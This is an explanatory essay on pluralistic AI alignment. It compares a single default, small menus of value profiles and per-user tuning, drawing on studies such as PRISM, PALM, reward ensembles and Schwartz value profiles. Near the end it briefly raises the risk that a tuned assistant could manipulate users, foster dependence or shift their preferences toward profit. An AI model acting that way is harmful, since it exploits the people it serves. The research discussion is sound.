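The silhouette score measures distance to another group, so it needs at least two groups, and Polis can never report just one. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis consultations and found that 74.6% of those with a reported count had two groups, the lowest number the procedure considers. When Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes, using the same range but without carrying over the software's earlier calculations, only 70 of 112 consultations kept the same number, while 33 gained groups and 9 lost some.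 Neither count is necessarily right. *Opinion Groups*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says there is no one "right way" to find such groups and that k-means is simple and limited.

K-means divides people into groups even when no groups exist. *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026) tested it on simulated data and found that, when the points formed one continuous cloud, the groups looked like arbitrary cuts through it. Even in data with clearer clusters, the silhouette score was highest for two groups, while another common criterion suggested four.

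### A spread with no natural gaps

The values people want from AI may well form such a cloud. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose among a default AI answer, a balanced answer and two answers that leaned towards opposite values. The main analysis covered two contrasts: traditional versus secular values, and security versus self-expression.

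In every country, people's average scores spread widely but had a single peak, near "balanced", with no gap in the middle where a provider could naturally divide people into groups. Averaging may have hidden some divisions, since a person who picks a traditional answer to one request and a secular answer to the next gets an average score near the centre. But neither a traditional nor a secular preset would suit that person well.

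A short menu can be useful even if people's values don't form natural groups. Suppose a value follows a bell curve. If a provider splits people at the middle and gives each half a profile set to that half's average, the two profiles account for 2/π, or about 64%, of the variation between people. Four well-placed profiles account for 88% and eight for 97%. These figures are close to the 60%, 88% and 93% for toxicity, though partly by luck, because the two measures differ. Still, the similarity means that a single scale from tolerant to sensitive could produce the toxicity result, without two distinct kinds of people.

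The number of separate things people disagree about matters more. With two unrelated values, splitting each at the middle takes four profiles to reach the same 64%. With ten, it takes 2¹⁰ (1,024). This may be why hate speech raters were harder to group than toxicity raters, because their descriptions listed profanity, stereotypes and strong opinions as separate sensitivities. A menu of profiles could work well for one political scale but badly for all of a person's values at once.

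The count also depends on which answers people get to compare. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers of 21 AI models, in English, clustered around secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model included no traditional answer, or none that stressed security. A study using sets like these would miss the people who want such answers and find too few groups.

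The researchers therefore built a new dataset, Community Alignment, by instructing a model to write answers that represent diverse values. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and at least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap makes it more suitable for counting groups than most earlier data, although the participants were paid annotators, not a random sample of users.

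### Countries, topics and changing priorities

For an earlier dataset that covers more countries, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 AI models and rate the answers. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, while a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. In the US sample, even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they compared up to four models. The ratings reflect tone, length and quality as well as values, so they show that tastes differ but not how many value profiles would satisfy them. They also come from English speakers on a crowdwork site, and Kirk and colleagues warn that samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings.

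In PRISM's simulations, non-white participants tended to be worse off when 100 white Americans chose one model for everybody than when a representative group chose. Demographic groups may be a poor basis for writing profiles, but a provider still needs them to check whom its menu of profiles serves badly.

The rankings also changed with the topic. One model did well when people discussed controversial subjects and poorly when they could talk about anything, and another did the reverse. The preferences people stated in advance were only weakly related to what they valued in an actual conversation with an AI system. The study's design may explain part of this, but the result is a reason not to sort people into groups permanently. For example, the daughter might express a firm belief in family duty on a survey but want something else from an adviser after her father's third fall.

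None of the grouping experiments asked people whether they liked the result. Sorensen and colleagues list that as future work, and some of their group descriptions would make strange presets. One for toxicity includes "Lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity", which may help predict a person's ratings, but the person wouldn't choose it from a menu. People may also not want an assistant that shares their values. PRISM participants rated the importance of an AI system reflecting their values at 54 out of 100 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89.

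## How much is lost by offering a few profiles?

Any short menu will leave most people with a profile that fits them only roughly. In a simple example, doubling the number of profiles halves the average distance between a person's views and the nearest profile. Suppose people disagree only about how much a grown child owes a frail parent, and their views are spread evenly from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The provider divides this range into k equal segments and puts a profile at the midpoint of each. The distance to the nearest profile is 0 for a person at a midpoint and 1/(2k) for a person at the edge of a segment, and the average is 1/(4k).

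With one profile, the average distance is 0.25. A second profile removes half of that, but going from nine to ten removes less than 0.003. If each profile also costs 0.01 on the same scale, for testing it and for the trouble of choosing, the total is

total(k) = 1/(4k) + 0.01k

The total loss, including a penalty of 0.01 per profile, falls from 0.26 with one profile to 0.145 with two, and is lowest, at 0.10, with five. Four or six profiles would be almost as good, at about 0.10 each. The penalty is invented, so five is only an illustration, but the best number changes slowly as the penalty changes. For a penalty of c per profile, the best number is 1/(2√c), so a quarter of the penalty would only double it, to ten.

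As with the groups of raters, the number of profiles needed grows quickly when people disagree about several unrelated things. Halving the distance on every one of d separate values takes about 2^d times as many profiles, or 32 times as many for five values. Each added profile therefore reduces the distance less, so the best menu isn't necessarily enormous. Suppose there are five values, distance is averaged over all of them, and the profiles form a rectangular grid. If each profile still adds 0.01 to the total, the best menu has four profiles, which split the range of two values in half and ignore the other three. Four is close to the best number for the line, but here it lowers the total only from 0.26 with one profile to 0.24, which barely justifies offering a menu.

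### What one model can average

In the example, a single profile sits in the middle of the population, but standard training does not reliably put it there. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) considers one model serving several types of user, each with their own reward function. It proves that, under mild conditions, the only sound way to combine these functions into one objective for the model is a weighted average, plus an optional constant.

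Choices between answers reveal only differences in score. If one type's scores all rose by ten points, nobody of that type would choose differently. But the result of a rule such as "maximise the score of the worst-off type" could change, because those ten points might change which type counted as worst off. The ranking of answers by average score would stay the same. Shirali and colleagues treat equal weight for each person as the natural choice, but they call this a social and policy question, and a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

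Training on pooled choices does not maximise this average. With enough data, it ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often each one wins against the alternatives that people happened to see. Shirali and colleagues give an example about the length of summaries, a matter of style, with three equally common types of user:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
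| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, and no type likes it much. But under the usual formula for choices, it wins about 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other two, so training favours it. Types A and C each choose it over the short summary about 73% of the time, and together their milder preferences outweigh type B's strong preference for the short one. Similarly, an answer about the father's care that nobody likes much could beat two answers that different people would have valued far more.

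The ranking also depends on which alternatives people see. Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. By changing how often each option came up in comparisons, they could alter the ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136.

Collecting more anonymous choices would not help, because there is a proof that no number of them is enough to recover the ranking by average score. A provider that knows which choices came from the same person can make an approximate correction. It can also train a separate reward model for each type of user and average the scores, but that takes much of the work of building several profiles, even though the provider offers only one.

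*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average satisfaction that a method achieves with the best that any single model could achieve. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and people pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. By the paper's formula, a method given one choice per person can, in the worst case, reach only about 39% of the best average. Standard training fits what the paper calls a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. It can do much worse than 39% when it also has to keep the new model close to the original, as it usually does.

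These are worst cases, and the losses are probably smaller in ordinary populations. A better-trained default alone might provide some of the apparent gain from a second profile.

### Matching a divided population

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with an ensemble, a weighted set of reward models that together represent a population's preferences. Each model's weight counts towards whichever answer it scores higher. Suppose 70% of people prefer the answer that tells the daughter to keep her father at home, and 30% prefer the one that recommends a care home. Training on a single reward model would push the assistant towards the majority's answer for everyone. A single model can only represent a 100 to 0 split, which misses the true share by at least 0.3, a squared error of at least 0.09. Two models,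 one with a weight of 0.7 that favours the first answer and one with a weight of 0.3 that favours the second, have no error.

In general, the share of an ensemble's weight that favours answer A over answer B is

p̂ = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(A) > rⱼ(B)]

where αⱼ is the weight of model j and the bracket counts as 1 if the model scores A higher and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the share of people who prefer A, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when the average of (p̂ − p)², over many questions and pairs of answers, is at most ε.

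Halpern and colleagues proved that about 1/ε reward models are enough for a squared error of ε, and the proof works like an opinion poll. Pick k people at random, give each a reward model that reproduces their choices, and weight the models equally. The share of these k people who prefer A differs from the true share only by sampling error, and the expected square of that error is at most 1/(4k). So 1/(4ε) models, rounded up, are enough. For a squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, that is 25 models, and for a typical error of 5 points it is 100.

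This formula doesn't include the number of values people disagree about, although that number was decisive in the earlier example. It is absent because a poll of 25 people can estimate a country's opinions without including anyone who agrees with a given citizen on everything. Suppose there is a second question, whether the state should pay for care homes, and all four combinations of views on the two questions are equally common. Two models, one answering yes to both questions and the other no to both, match the even split on each question exactly. Yet half of the people hold mixed views, and either model will contradict them on one question.

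Pairwise calibration measures how well a set of models represents a population, but a menu has to suit individuals. The measure is better suited to other uses that Halpern and colleagues suggest, such as showing people a range of answers or drawing a model at random for each request. They also note that infinitely many mixtures of people could produce the same preference shares, so a calibrated ensemble need not correspond to any real groups.

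They also asked whether an ensemble must include extreme models to be accurate. A model's disagreement score is the chance that it and a random person prefer different answers. For any number b of at least 2, a model is an outlier if its score exceeds b times the lowest achievable score plus (b + 1)√ε. Outliers can hold at most 1/(b − 1) of the ensemble's weight, and dropping them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(b − 1))².

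This works well where people mostly agree. If the lowest achievable disagreement is 5%, ε is 0.0001 and b is 11, an outlier is a model that disagrees with people more than 67% of the time. Such models hold at most a tenth of the weight, and without them the typical miss is no more than 11 points. The guarantee is much weaker on contested questions. In one dataset that Halpern and colleagues used, an average of 37% of people disagreed with the majority. With b at 3, a model would have to disagree more than 111% of the time to be an outlier, which is impossible. If b is small enough for outliers to exist, they could hold more than half of the weight under the theorem. Dropping them may still do little harm in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that, and some of them could represent the views of a real minority.

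They trained eight small reward models one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. They used four datasets: two of people's judgments of chatbot answers, one of summaries of Reddit posts, and one in which ten existing reward models stood in for people. The benchmark was an ideal single model that always picks the majority's answer. On new questions, two to four models together beat this benchmark in every dataset, and the gains faded at around six models.

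The benchmark is hard for weak models to beat, so the result is good evidence that a few models can capture much of the disagreement in such data. But most of that disagreement was about which answer was more helpful or which summary was better. In the examples Halpern and colleagues print, the models differ mainly in tone and emphasis. For the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, one model favoured a cautious answer about spiritual guidance, and another favoured a cautious answer about which parts have historical support. The researchers think a neutral answer is often safer for highly contested issues.

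### A small portfolio for every weighting

A menu needs a guarantee about each user rather than about the population's averages. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, provide one for a portfolio, a small set of models chosen so that every user has one that suits them nearly as well as a custom model. They assume that a provider can score answers on several objectives and that a user's preferences are a set of weights on those objectives, adding up to 1. Someone who gives brevity 0.3 and helpfulness 0.7 wants the model with the highest value of

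0.3 × brevity + 0.7 × helpfulness

with, optionally, a penalty for straying too far from the original model. There are infinitely many possible weightings, but a model trained for one of them is often nearly the best for its neighbours too.

Their method, PALM, has three steps, the first of which lays a grid over the possible weightings. PALM spaces the grid points by ratio because even spacing would be wasteful. Moving a weight from 0.10 to 0.05 halves its importance, while moving it from 0.60 to 0.55 changes little. PALM stops refining the grid when a weight is close to zero.

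The second step trains a model only where the existing ones might not be good enough. PALM can often check this without any training, because the best achievable score at a mixture of two weightings is never higher than the same mixture of their best scores. Suppose the best score is 0.80 when only brevity counts and 0.60 when only helpfulness counts. With equal weights, no model can score above 0.70. If an existing model already scores 0.68 there, it is within 3% of the best, so PALM doesn't train a new one. The last step drops models whose weightings are already covered by others.

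The proven limit on the size of the portfolio, for d objectives, is

d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d−1)

where μ sets the ratio between neighbouring grid points and α is the smallest weight, relative to the largest, that the grid distinguishes from zero. For two objectives, with μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this gives 2 × (2 + 60 × 4.605), or at most 556 models. Each user would then have a model within 20% of the best achievable score, minus a further allowance that depends on the size of the scores and the penalty. With three objectives the limit is about 232,000.

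The portfolios in the experiments were far smaller. The table gives the largest percentage by which the best model in the portfolio fell short of a custom one, among the 20 to 200 weightings that Kim and colleagues tested for each task:

| Objectives | 1 model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity and helpfulness (maths) | 7.8% | 2.5% | 2.3% | – | – | – |
| Helpfulness and safety | 44.5% | 5.4% | 1.6% | 0.04% | – | – |
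| Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | – | – | 3.5% | 3.4% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Four qualities, including coherence and safety | – | 17.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% | 6.8% | – |

The figures 556 and three differ mainly because the limit allows for the worst case, in which every grid point needs its own model. For the task in the last row, the grid had 14,911 points, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 models and kept five.

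Three, four, five and six are the largest sizes that Kim and colleagues reported for these tasks, not proven minimums. Another method might reach the same gaps with fewer models, and a provider that wanted smaller gaps might need more. In the last row, the gap was still falling at five models. Each gap is measured against a custom model made by the same method from the same small base model, so a gap near zero does not mean the answers were good.

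Which models a portfolio contains can matter more than how many. On the four-quality task, two models chosen by PALM had a worst gap of 17.6%, while three models with evenly spaced weights had a worst gap of 38.4%. A small portfolio also loses less when the objectives are similar. The worst gap for a portfolio of three models built for those four qualities rose only from 14.2% to 16.7% when Kim and colleagues tested it on all 19 qualities that their reward model scores. Many of the 19 overlapped, so they acted like fewer than 19 separate dimensions.

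A provider could avoid training separate models. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies a single model that takes the user's weights as input and adapts to them. This would remove one reason to keep the number of settings small, but people would still have to choose among the settings, and the provider would still have to test them.

### Do these results hold for contested values?

The objectives in these experiments were mostly qualities such as brevity, coherence and humour, which could plausibly be scored automatically. Safety is closer to a value, but a basic level of it should be part of the rules all profiles share rather than an option users can choose.

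An example from Kim and colleagues suggests that weights on qualities such as helpfulness and safety can still change moral advice. They asked a small model whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, and varied the weights on these two objectives. With all the weight on one, the model answered that it depends on your perspective. With all the weight on the other, it answered "No, it is not wrong". At a weighting of about 70 to 30, it answered that people generally consider it wrong. This verdict did not lie between the verdicts at the extremes. It is a single example from an old model, but it is a good reason to judge a preset by reading its answers rather than by its weights.

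The guarantee also assumes that each user gets the right model. Kim and colleagues recognise that people find it hard to choose weights before seeing the results, and suggest using the portfolio as a menu of presets. A menu makes the choice easier, but people can still choose the wrong preset. On the line from the first example, if everyone picks the nearest of five profiles, the average distance between a user and their profile is 0.05. If everyone picked at random, it would be 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from a single profile in the middle. Once the cost of the profiles is included, the menu of five is worse than one profile if more than about 57% of people choose at random. A default in the middle would protect people who never open the menu, but people who misread it could still pick the wrong profile.

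A deeper problem is that some reasonable preferences do not correspond to any set of weights. Suppose the provider scores three answers to the daughter on how well they respect her father's wish and her own freedom:

- Keeping him at home scores 1 and 0.
- The care home scores 0 and 1.
- Paid help for part of the week scores 0.4 on both.

Whatever the weights, one of the first two answers gets at least 0.5, and the third always gets 0.4. But someone who thinks neither person should have to give up everything would choose the third, and a portfolio that covered every possible weighting could still leave it out. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) criticises weighted sums for this reason and because a high enough score for helpfulness can outweigh a severe violation of safety or law. Shared rules that no weight can override would deal with the second problem. The provider could address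 the first by scoring balance as a separate objective, but only if it saw the need in advance.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. The paper concludes that there are no correct weights for them. Writing the values down as principles doesn't avoid this problem, because the system still needs a way to choose between principles when they conflict.

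This objection is weaker against a menu than against a single default. A preset called "family duty" only needs to give advice that the people who choose it would endorse on reflection, and it can do that without the correct weights. But the objection does undermine the percentages. Nobody can say what 2% less loyalty than one wanted would mean, although a 2% shortfall in a weighted score has a fairly clear meaning when the objectives are brevity and helpfulness.

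The most direct evidence on values comes from Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*. They gave American adults ten dilemmas, each of which set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little in savings wants to resign after a bad day, and the assistant can discuss the consequences first or just write the letter. The researchers analyzed responses from 1,649 people and calculated each value's weight as the share of a person's consistent choices that favored it. They also gave the same dilemmas to 23 AI models to measure the models' defaults.

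They then compared menus by "regret", the average shortfall from the best fit that any profile could provide. When people could pick the best of all 23 defaults, regret was 0.140. With just two profiles, one devoted entirely to honesty and the other to autonomy, it was 0.074, or 47% lower.

The apparent strong support for a very short menu depends heavily on how Mitic and colleagues measured fit. They multiplied a person's weight on each value by the profile's weight on it and added up the results. By this formula, the best fit for someone who gives honesty 30% and safety 25% is an assistant that gives honesty 100%, which hardly anyone would want. Mitic and colleagues state that both the 47% and the finding that such extreme profiles fit best depend on the formula.

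The distance between a person's weights and the nearest profile's would be closer to what people probably mean by a good fit. The researchers report that their general conclusions also hold with this measure, but a second profile would probably help less than it does on the line, because the single scale that best summarised the differences between people's priorities accounted for only 35% of the variation. In the earlier example with five separate values, a second profile removes only a tenth of the average distance, compared with half on the line.

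Averages also hide which groups are served worst. Mitic and colleagues proved that when the menu has to be small enough, a provider cannot in general give everyone the best available fit and also keep regret equal across groups. With up to three of the extreme profiles, the worst-served group's average regret never fell below 0.09. The menu of honesty and autonomy has no profile for safety, the top priority of 32.6% of participants. This omission adds little regret by their measure, because most of those people ranked safety only slightly above their second choice. The menu also has no profile for equity, which was the top priority of only 7.6%, but those participants had the strongest preferences of all.

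## What does tuning to each person add?

A menu built around honesty and autonomy has no profile for people who care most about equity. Per-user tuning should avoid such gaps, because the provider doesn't have to guess in advance which kinds of people need a profile. The main obstacle is data, because training a reward model usually takes thousands of choices between pairs of answers, and hardly anyone would make that many to set up a chatbot.

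### A personal mix of shared parts

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, get by with 10 to 20 choices per person. They assume that people's tastes are different mixtures of the same few ingredients. Each ingredient is a base reward function, φ, which scores every answer, and each person has a weight, λ, for each function. Person i's score for answer y to question x is

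rᵢ(x, y) = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ · φⱼ(x, y)

Everyone shares the same reward functions, but each person weights them differently. Suppose one function rewards respect for the father's wish and another rewards protecting the daughter's own life. An answer that favors keeping him at home scores 1 on the first function and 0 on the second, and an answer that favors the care home scores 0 and 1. Under the standard logistic formula for choices, a daughter with weights of 2 and 1 would pick the answer that keeps him at home about 73% of the time. With weights of 0.5 and 2, she would pick it about 18% of the time.

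To learn the functions, the method needs many people to compare the same pairs of answers. It finds the main patterns in a table of each person's choices, then trains a neural network to refine them. Nobody has to name the functions beforehand, so one of them could capture a taste for balanced answers that a fixed list of objectives might leave out. For a new person, the system estimates only the weights. It picks each comparison to resolve what is most uncertain about the weights, and 15 comparisons chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. The weights then steer an existing model's answers without retraining.

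Shenfeld and colleagues tried this on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the person's weights. In the other 15, volunteers chose between a tuned answer and an ordinary one from GPT-4o, and they preferred the tuned answer 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). This is mostly evidence about tone, because the base functions came from simulated users with traits such as a preference for long or short answers, and two of the main patterns were formality and conciseness.

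A second test used PRISM, the conversations with people from 75 countries, which include contested topics. PRISM's participants did not all rate the same answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the missing ratings. After ten choices from each new user, tuned replies beat untuned ones 80.2% of the time, compared with only 61.9% for replies that followed instructions the participants had written themselves. A language model also judged these comparisons, so the results show that the method can recover simulated preferences but are weaker evidence that it can recover real ones.

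On PRISM, accuracy improved little beyond six base functions. Each function is a dimension on which people differ, not a type of person, so six functions can describe many more than six profiles. If a person can like, dislike or be indifferent to each of six qualities, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and finer weights make the number practically unlimited. Even a menu that only split each dimension in two would need 64 profiles, while per-user tuning needs six numbers per person.

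Real dimensions differ in importance, so a shorter menu could still capture a good part of the variation. The figure of six also depends on the test, which allowed 40 choices per user. With more choices, the system could estimate more weights.

If the people in the training data barely differ on some value, a method that relies on shared functions may never learn one for that value, and no mixture of the others can replace it. Kang (2026) proves a related result in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*. If users' weights vary enough to reveal every dimension that could change the best answer, the total loss from poor recommendations stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Otherwise, the loss can keep growing. So people who care most about equity would still depend on the provider having recruited enough people like them.

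### Advice fitted to a person's values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested tuning to values more directly. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and dominance. A nationally representative sample of 959 Americans filled in a 57-item questionnaire. The researchers measured each person's scores against that person's own average, so each profile showed which values the person placed above others. They then picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each value.

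Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas that set values against each other, and the researchers kept 132 of them for the final test. With every profile facing every dilemma, each method of tuning produced 20,064 pieces of advice. Another model rated how strongly each reply expressed the values at stake. The "match" in the table is the correlation between the reply's ranking of those values and the person's own, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are the results for a small Llama model:

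| What the system used | Match | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Only the relevant values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Relevant values plus extra training | 0.52 | 3.41 |

The system rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplies this by the person's score for that value, and keeps the two values with the highest results. It also picks up to two relevant values that the person ranks below average, and instructs the model to prioritize the first two over these. Suppose the daughter scores 1.5 on pleasure, 1.2 on freedom of action, 0.4 on caring and −0.8 on tradition. Pleasure is her highest score, but the system would leave it out because it has little to do with her father's care. It would prioritize freedom of action and caring over tradition.

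Supplying only the relevant values raised the match by 0.24 over supplying nothing (95% interval: 0.23 to 0.25), and by 0.08 over supplying the whole profile (0.07 to 0.09). The order was the same on a Qwen model and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that a full profile dilutes the useful information, but a shorter list was apparently not enough. When they left out the lower-priority values, the match fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about the level of the whole profile. The improvement seems to depend on also telling the model which of the values at stake should give way. The measure favours this method somewhat, since it counts only values that the system's own classifier marked as relevant.

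Human readers noticed a much smaller change. When 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values, they rated the targeted values 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale in tuned replies than in untuned ones. They did not see replies from the best-matching version, which had extra training. The researchers defined success as consistency with the profile, so they did not ask whether people preferred the tailored advice.

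The default served some people much worse than others. Among people who put dominance first, the match rose from −0.04 with no tuning to 0.41 with the strongest method. Among those who put caring first, it rose from 0.20 to 0.57. Tuning helped the first group more, but its match was still lower, probably because ordinary training pushes models towards kindness and caution.

The strongest method trained one small add-on for each of 19 values and combined two at a time, giving 171 possible pairs. But the study didn't compare this with a short menu of presets. A few presets, each shared by people with similar priorities, might have achieved much of the gain, as eight shared profiles did for predicting US opinions. The 152 people were also unusually varied by design, so the benefit for a typical user could be smaller.

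Conflicts of this kind may be rare in everyday use. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a model classify 10,000 opening requests to chatbots. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those, or about one in 435 of all requests, involved a clear clash of values. This count misses clashes that emerge later in a conversation or in other kinds of task. One answer about how to look after a father might also matter more to a person than hundreds about spreadsheets.

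### Can a model work out what one person wants?

A tuned system has to predict which answer will suit a person. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized RewardBench*, using 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came with a list of points the asker wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered them and one that avoided them, and reward models had to pick the first. The test is about personal needs more than tone or values. In one case, the asker had a problem at work and wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, but the worse answer gave technical detail instead.

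The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, compared with 50% for guessing. In the main test it had no information about the asker, so these scores show how well it can do with general good sense alone. Slight differences in quality may also have helped. Human raters gave the preferred answers on society 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the others 4.30. Once the model had the asker's actual criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. Such a model can easily apply a person's criteria, so the main difficulty is finding out what they are.

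Ma and colleagues found that general reward models mostly became less accurate when given ten of the asker's earlier questions. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when they trained a separate model to turn that history into a list of likely criteria for the question at hand. This fits the Schwartz study, where a full profile worked less well than the part relevant to the dilemma. Newer models may be better at selecting the relevant information themselves.

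Learned weights can also duplicate what a written description already does. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared reward factorisation with several other methods on a task based on Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews. With a summary of the user in its prompt, the model wrote 64 explanations of why something would suit that user, and each method picked one. Each pick's score, from 0 to 1, measured its overlap with the user's own words. Replacing the user's learned weights with those of a different user changed the score by at most 0.0008, so the summary had apparently done nearly all the personalising.

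That is hard to reconcile with the PRISM simulation, where learned weights clearly beat written instructions, although the two tests measure different things. Kang calls the evidence for personalised methods mixed, and cites work by Rezk and colleagues in which systems without personalisation often did as well as personalised ones, or better.

### The case for tuning to individuals

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and directness gets a poor fit on all three. If 60% of people share the majority taste on each of five unrelated matters, only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, share it on all five, so most people have a minority taste on at least one.

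Gârbacea adds that tuning would let people define their own values and spare them from explaining those values in every prompt. The paper also cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing a headline in a particular author's style, which is largely a matter of tone.

Much of this is an argument against a single default, and a menu of presets would also address it. One of Gârbacea's diagrams shows users in separate clusters, with the pooled model in the empty space between them. A preset for each cluster would solve that problem. The case for tuning to each person is stronger if people are spread across many dimensions without clear gaps, as the survey of five countries suggested for the values it measured.

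Gârbacea answers six objections, and the replies on practical matters are the most convincing. One objection is that tuning costs too much. Gârbacea points to systems that serve thousands of small add-ons from one graphics processor, and to methods that learn from a few examples. Another is that companies should improve their models' basic abilities first. Gârbacea replies that adapting to a user's expertise is part of doing the job well and adds little cost.

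Some people think current assistants are good enough. Gârbacea responds that satisfied users have never tried an assistant tuned to them, and that high average satisfaction can hide people who get poor service. Both points are fair, but they don't show that users would prefer a tuned assistant. A blind trial could settle the question, but the only one described here had 28 people and was mostly about tone.

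The objection that preferences change with mood and context is more serious. Gârbacea sees this as a reason to model preferences better, by separating stable tastes from passing ones. That seems feasible for a preference for short answers. It is harder for values, because a person may face a decision like the daughter's only once, so the system would have no earlier cases to learn from.

If every user gets different behaviour, outsiders may be unable to hold a company to any standard. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which keeps accuracy and safety the same for everyone. An auditor would still have to check both across millions of versions, and personalised training can itself weaken safety.

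Critics also fear that a system with a detailed picture of someone's values and weaknesses could manipulate them. Gârbacea replies that a single default influences people too, by making them more alike. She cites an experiment in which heavy use of language models led to almost 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. I expect this reply to satisfy few critics, because a default's influence doesn't make a personal profile any safer to hold. Gârbacea concedes elsewhere that a tuned system might gradually shift people's preferences in directions that make money.

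Gârbacea advocates tuning to each person and considers style, length and level of expertise clearly suitable for it, but would allow tuning on value-laden topics only with openness, user control and protection against reinforcing harmful patterns.

### Limits set by society

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, compare a tuned model to a bespoke suit. An off-the-rack suit may fit well, especially on someone of average build, but a tailor can do better for everyone else. They accept that tuning could make assistants more useful and stop one culture's values from dominating, but warn that the same features bring risks. They list these risks without estimating how likely or severe each is.

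Privacy is the plainest example. To recall that the daughter nursed her mother at home and regretted it, the system has to store that painful fact. A more sympathetic assistant may also lead her to reveal more. Kirk and colleagues think that profiling is a greater danger when the system infers what people want, while explicit ratings are more likely to reinforce existing biases. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) similarly warns that a reward model trained only on someone's past feedback may exaggerate that person's more extreme preferences. A declared profile therefore protects privacy better, but can still hold people to views they have outgrown.

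People could come to depend on an assistant because it suits them well. The better it suits them, the less reason they have to consult anyone else, and a company that earns money from users' attention has little reason to discourage that dependence.

Kirk and colleagues also worry about the loss of a shared social world. Suppose the daughter and her brother each ask their own assistant about their father. Her assistant starts from her need to work, while his starts from family duty, and both siblings come to the family meeting believing that an impartial adviser agrees with them. If both assistants used the same default, the siblings would at least have read similar advice, even if neither liked it.

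The proposed solution has three layers, each bound by the ones above it. The law forbids some outputs for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets further limits, so one might allow a far-right or far-left assistant and another might not. Users can then adjust the assistant within those limits.

This works for dangerous content, but it leaves most disputes about values to companies. It also does little about privacy, dependence or the divided family, because these problems can arise even when every reply is lawful and within company policy. Limits on what the system may store and infer would address privacy more directly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also argue that anyone who uses value profiles should first get people's consent and let them withdraw it later.

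The amount of data a provider stores also depends on how finely it divides its users. It stores one choice per person with a menu and 19 scores per person with the Schwartz questionnaire. For rare and important decisions, it may not need to store anything. The most useful information in the Schwartz study was which of the values at stake should give way. An assistant could ask the daughter that before advising her, then delete the answer.

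## Did personalised feeds polarise their users?

The worry that a brother and sister with different assistants will drift apart is an older worry about the internet, applied to chatbots. Search engines and social media have personalised what each user sees for well over a decade, so researchers have had time to test whether this divides people. They have studied which political content people see, so their evidence is more relevant to value profiles than to tone profiles. It is still indirect, because a feed selects what other people have written, while an assistant writes the answer itself.

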